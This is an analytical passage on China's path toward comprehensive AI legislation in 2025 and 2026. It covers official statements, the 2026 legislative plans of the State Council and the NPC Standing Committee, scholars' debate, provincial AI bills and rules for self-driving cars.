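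Only one sentence covered legislation, in an item mostly about investment, public funding and procurement. The State Council called for better AI laws, regulations and ethical codes, and for officials to "advance legislative work related to the healthy development of AI". The May plan had used almost the same wording, so the phrase was probably deliberate. The State Council again named no bill, ministry or date, although it had set numerical targets for adoption.

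The only change to a national statute in this group was the amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, China's basic law on online security, in force since 2017. The Standing Committee first reviewed the draft amendment in September 2025 and received 162 public comments, according to China Daily's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025). It reviewed the draft again in October and passed it later that month. The amendment took effect on 1 January 2026.

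Wang Xiang, spokesman for the Legislative Affairs Commission, said the revision would address the new challenges AI creates online and promote its "healthy and orderly development" (Cao, 2025, *China plans to revise Cybersecurity Law to address challenges imposed by AI*). He said the new AI provisions call for support for basic research and key technologies, better infrastructure, stronger ethical standards, tighter safety regulation and the healthy development of the industry (An, *China to Update Cybersecurity Law to Keep Pace With AI Boom*).

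These are mostly tasks for the state. The AI article does not require companies to apply for a licence, test a model or report an accident. The amendment also raised fines and clarified penalties, but those apply to the law's other duties. Werner credits the amendment with much more, including labelling rules, penalties for deepfakes and a ban on social scoring, and calls it China's first "de facto AI regulatory regime". The spokesman outlined none of these measures, and the labelling rules were already in force.

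The scholars' drafts each have more than 70 articles on questions this one leaves open, such as who needs a permit and who pays when an AI system causes harm. By December 2025, the internet authorities were considering a stopgap AI rulebook, MLex reported.

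## 2026: the government calls for comprehensive AI legislation

Chinese officials called for AI legislation repeatedly in 2026, and most of the later calls were stronger than the first ones. No official published a draft, named a drafter or gave a date. The table lists the main statements, with the original Chinese where the exact wording matters.

| Date | Who | What they would do | To what |
|---|---|---|---|
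| 9 March | Zhao Leji, chairman of the NPC Standing Committee | strengthen research on | AI legislation |
| 12 March | He Rong, justice minister | accelerate research on | AI legislation |
| 11 May | State Council's plan | accelerate (加快推进) | comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI |
| 11 May | NPC Standing Committee's plan | press ahead with research and drafting (抓紧开展调研和起草) | legislative projects on the healthy development of AI |
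| 27 May | Wu Zeng, vice-minister of justice | speed up researching and advancing (加快研究推进) | comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI |
| 31 July | Jiang Yi, National Development and Reform Commission | speed up the legislative process for | the AI Law |
| 3 November | Wang Ruomeng, National Development and Reform Commission | accelerate (加快推进) | basic, comprehensive AI legislation (基础性综合性立法) |

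### From research to an "AI Law"

In the March statements, officials promised only research on AI legislation. Zhao's *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee* (2026) listed more than 30 laws that the committee would enact or revise that year, from a finance law to the Teachers Law. It mentioned AI after the list, in a sentence about further research, so Zhao evidently did not expect lawmakers to pass an AI law in 2026.

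Three days later He Rong made a similar promise about AI and the "low-altitude economy", which covers drones and other low-flying aircraft. She also said the government would introduce regulations on airspace management that year, according to Xinhua's *Minister: China to accelerate legislative research on AI* (2026). But in May the State Council listed the airspace regulations only in the lower tier, among those in preparation. An undated promise of research is therefore a weak basis for predicting legislation.

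The State Council dropped the word "research" in its May plan, but the Ministry of Justice soon brought it back. State television reported that Wu Zeng, a vice-minister of justice, told a press briefing on 27 May that the government would research and advance the comprehensive AI legislation. In the same list of tasks, Wu said it would "enact" regulations on a unified national market. The extra word may reflect how far the work has got, which the ministry should know because it examines draft bills, or it may have been a habit of speech.

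Jiang Yi's July statement is the only one of the seven that names a law. Jiang, the spokesman of the National Development and Reform Commission, said China should speed up the AI Law and try to offer a model of AI governance with Chinese characteristics, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI Law: NDRC to Speed Up Legislation*. He also called for the government to deal with AI's effects on the economy and jobs. The technology site IT Home named the law in its headline but not in the article, which focused on Jiang's plans for monitoring AI risks and responding to emergencies.

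In November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the commission's innovation and high-tech department, went back to the general wording and added the word "basic". The day before, the Beijing News had reported a similar but vaguer call for AI-related legislation from Yang Xiangbin of the Ministry of Justice.

According to Caixin, Wang described two lines of work. The basic legislation would draw on China's experience of governing AI and provide the "four beams and eight pillars" (a Chinese expression for a building's main structure) of the legal system for AI. Alongside it, the government would improve legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, and set safety standards and ethical rules that apply throughout an AI system's life cycle. This suggests a general law with more specific rules beneath it. Caixin reported no provisions, drafter or timetable.

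The two most forceful statements after May came from the planning commission, although the science ministry was leading the drafting in 2024. The commission may have taken a larger role in the drafting, which would fit Singer and Sheehan's account of its growing influence over AI policy. But Jiang and Wang were speaking at general briefings on the economy and the new five-year plan, and neither said that responsibility for the drafting had moved.

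### The two May plans side by side

In its sentence on AI, the State Council calls for faster comprehensive legislation. It also calls for better legislation on important uses of AI and on the things all AI depends on, namely data, computing power, algorithms, property rights, network security and supply-chain security.

In the second half, China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) uses the translation "intellectual property rights", but the Chinese text, as Legal Daily quotes it, has only "property rights" (产权), which could also cover rights in data. "Legislation" also doesn't have to mean a separate statute for each subject, since the same plan includes a State Council regulation on the security of industrial and supply chains.

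The plan's annex lists 14 bills for submission and 28 in preparation, none of which is an AI law. None of the 24 numbered administrative regulations is on AI either.

The NPC Standing Committee's plan has 15 bills carried over from earlier sessions and 19 for a first review. AI is in the lower tier, the preliminary review projects, which lists 22 laws to write or revise and four subjects without titles: the tax system, support for agriculture, online violence and the healthy development of AI. As in the two previous years, the committee promises to review these projects only if circumstances allow.

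These plans are compatible because they serve different purposes. In the preface to its plan, the State Council tells ministries what to work on, and in the annex it lists the bills it expects to submit or is preparing. The Standing Committee is planning its own sessions. Ministries can speed up work on a bill that is still far from ready, while lawmakers have no reason yet to reserve time for it.

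However, this does not fully explain why the AI law did not return to the State Council's preparatory list. The State Council may not have decided whether "comprehensive legislation" should be one law, or what to call it. It may also have wanted to avoid more headlines about a bill that was not coming.

A low place in the Standing Committee's plan does not necessarily keep a bill off its agenda. For 2026, the committee listed a revision of the Lawyers Law as a preliminary project and did not list a revision of the National Defence Mobilization Law by name, yet both bills were on its agenda in August, according to Xinhua. But the State Council had put both on its numbered submission list, with a drafter for each. The AI law has no such entry, which is a stronger reason than its place in the committee's plan to doubt that lawmakers would receive it in 2026.

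The State Council could still submit an AI bill, which could easily qualify under the annex's final category. That category covers unlisted projects, including any that the Party's Central Committee assigns and any urgently needed to develop "new productive forces", the Party's term for advanced industries.

### Whether to wait

Two months after the plans came out, Legal Daily asked two scholars what kind of AI legislation China should pass. Zhi Zhenfeng of CASS argued for separate rules in each field first and a unified law "when conditions are ripe".

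He gave three reasons. Short, targeted rules had already dealt with problems such as the misuse of facial recognition. AI is used in such different ways that a law covering everything could become a set of empty principles. Finally, court cases and local legislation would give the drafters of a national law something to learn from.

Zhi's conditions for a general law are that lawmakers understand how AI develops, how industry uses it and how the existing rules work in practice. These conditions are sensible, but he did not say how to judge when lawmakers had met them. Since AI keeps changing, the first condition could justify waiting almost indefinitely.

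His priorities for the next three to five years are also somewhat at odds with waiting. He wants clear rules on training data and data ownership, a division of liability between developers, providers and users, and a higher legal rank for the current ministry rules on algorithm registration and safety assessment. Lawmakers could do this through separate measures, but the scholars' draft AI laws cover much the same subjects.

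Dai Xin, a deputy dean of Peking University's law school, was more interested in what the legislation should do than in when to pass it. He wants it to concentrate on a two-part framework. The first part would set out the social values and rights that everyone in the AI industry has to take seriously. The second would establish which body decides which questions, and by what procedure. The framework would give companies clear ways to comply and some room for trial and error, along with protections for the public that maintain its trust in the technology.

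Zhi's worry about changing technology would apply less to Dai's framework, because rules on who decides can last longer than rules on particular products. The framework would also require the ministries to settle their overlapping powers, which may be the hardest part of the law to agree on.

The English version, China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), combines the two men's answers without indicating who said what, so Zhi's preference for waiting looks like a joint position.

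In October, Liaowang, a weekly magazine published by Xinhua, interviewed scholars and local officials who said the central government needed to move faster on questions that local rules cannot settle. They wanted national law to state that an AI system is not a legal person and that people are responsible for what it does, and to divide that responsibility among those who provide, deploy and use a service. They also asked for rules on intellectual property in training data and AI output.

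This is a call for national rules on particular questions, and lawmakers could adopt some of them without a general AI law. Still, the interviewees were already writing or studying the local legislation that Zhi wants to learn from, and they thought it had revealed gaps in national law.

### Provincial and city AI bills

Shenzhen and Shanghai passed the first local AI statutes in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. A second, larger wave of local bills came in 2026. According to Liaowang, by mid-October bills in Jiangsu province and the cities of Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen had reached their first review, and Guangzhou's was about to have its third. Guangdong province and the city of Hangzhou had asked the public for comments on their drafts.

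All of these bills are officially about promoting AI or its industry, and much of their content supports companies through computing power, public data, investment funds and lists of tasks for which public bodies want AI. They also have more safety rules than the 2022 statutes, though most of these collect existing national requirements, such as algorithm registration, content labels and ethics reviews. The bills keep the earlier approach of assessing high-risk uses in advance and relying mainly on disclosure and later checks for other uses.

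Jiangsu's bill goes further on explanations. It would let people ask an AI provider for an easily understood explanation of an algorithm's decision that may affect their rights in public administration, health care, finance, the courts and other important fields. For example, someone could presumably ask why an algorithm had rejected their loan application. The CASS group's Model Law proposed a similar duty for the whole country. The Jiangsu bill would also require generative AI providers to prevent illegal content, review their systems' output and have emergency procedures.

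Jiangsu's lawmakers first reviewed the bill in July and took comments until 31 October. The Yangtse Evening Post reported in August that they planned a second review in November and a vote at the full provincial congress in early 2027. If they keep to this timetable, Jiangsu could have an AI statute before the State Council publishes a national draft.

Guangdong's bill was at an earlier stage. The province was still inviting comments in mid-September, and by mid-October its standing committee had not yet held a first review. A clause on the "token economy" would promote the production, allocation and use of tokens. Tokens are the small pieces of text or other data that an AI model processes, and companies often charge for AI by the token. Hangzhou's draft has a similar clause.

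Guangdong can also draw on four years of experience in Shenzhen, its largest technology centre. Shenzhen's 2022 statute required the government to publish lists of possible uses for AI. The city's lawmakers inspected the results and found that officials had sometimes paid more attention to publishing the lists than to getting the AI into use. They recommended changes, which the city included in later policies. Zhi hopes for lessons of this kind, but this one concerns industrial policy and offers little guidance on how to control a dangerous system.

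Hangzhou's draft is the most adventurous of the group. It has a chapter on open source, a subject on which the scholars' drafts differ sharply. Public bodies that use algorithms to help make decisions would have to disclose the basic logic and main parameters and keep records of the process. Another clause is meant to stop employers from using AI as an excuse for malicious layoffs.

Wen Yuheng of China University of Political Science and Law told Liaowang that the similar rules in these bills amount to a partial consensus that national lawmakers could use. That seems right for registration and safety assessment, where the cities mostly repeat national rules. The bills differ on explanations. Jiangsu's bill would let affected people demand a reason for a decision, while Hangzhou's would have algorithm providers assess fairness and tell users about the system's principles and limits. A company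 with customers in both places would have to comply with both, and the burden would grow as more provinces legislated.

### Self-driving cars in the road traffic bill

The State Council's most concrete AI proposal of 2026 was in the revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which reached lawmakers in August. The bill would make manufacturers and importers responsible for traffic violations by self-driving cars. Before a car could go on the road, it would have to pass a test of whether it follows traffic rules, and its owner would have to register it, People's Daily reported.

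Manufacturers and importers would have to ensure the car is safe on the road and protect it against cyberattacks and data leaks. They could not make false or exaggerated claims about what the self-driving function can do. Lawmakers would decide who is responsible for the car, and the Ministry of Public Security would lead the drafting of detailed procedures for handling violations.

Another provision, which covers a much more common use of AI, would bar online platforms from using algorithms to force, encourage or tolerate traffic violations by their workers. A food delivery company, for instance, could violate this rule by setting delivery times that its riders can meet only by running red lights.

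The bill is a good example of the approach Zhi prefers. Its drafters could write a specific test and a specific duty because they knew what the machine was for. A general AI law would need wording that also suits a chatbot or a medical scanner. But the bill does not help people harmed by other kinds of AI, and the Standing Committee did not take it up again at its November session, so it remained unfinished.

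### The position in December 2026

The government had still not published an official draft by early December, and the Standing Committee had not reviewed an AI bill. The agenda for its session of 2 to 6 November did not include one (Legal Daily, *25th Session of the NPC Standing Committee to Open on 2 November*, 2026). At that session, lawmakers ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, but the vote did not advance the domestic AI law.

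There was no sign of a finished bill at the Ministry of Justice either. By mid-September the ministry had finished reviewing 37 legislative projects that year, according to *Ministry of Justice Has Reviewed 37 Legislative Projects This Year* (Qi, 2026). Vice-minister Li Mingzheng gave several examples, including the finance and road traffic bills, but did not mention an AI bill. Because he did not list all 37, the omission is only weak evidence that the ministry had not finished reviewing one.

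Better evidence may come from the legislature's education and science committee, which revealed the "framework draft" in 2024. In November the Standing Committee approved five other committees' reports on the bills that delegates had proposed in 2026, but the education and science committee's report was not among them. When that report appears, it may show whether the science ministry is still in charge of the AI law and how much of the law it has written.

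The Standing Committee's plan for 2027 had not appeared either. Its leaders approved the 2026 plan in principle on 24 December 2025, amended it in April and published it in May. If they follow the same schedule, they will decide on AI's place in the 2027 plan later in December but may not publish the plan until spring.

The current legislature's term ends in March 2028. Three reviews usually take six to fourteen months, so an AI bill submitted by January 2027 would probably pass before the term ends, while one submitted after September 2027 would probably be left to the next legislature.
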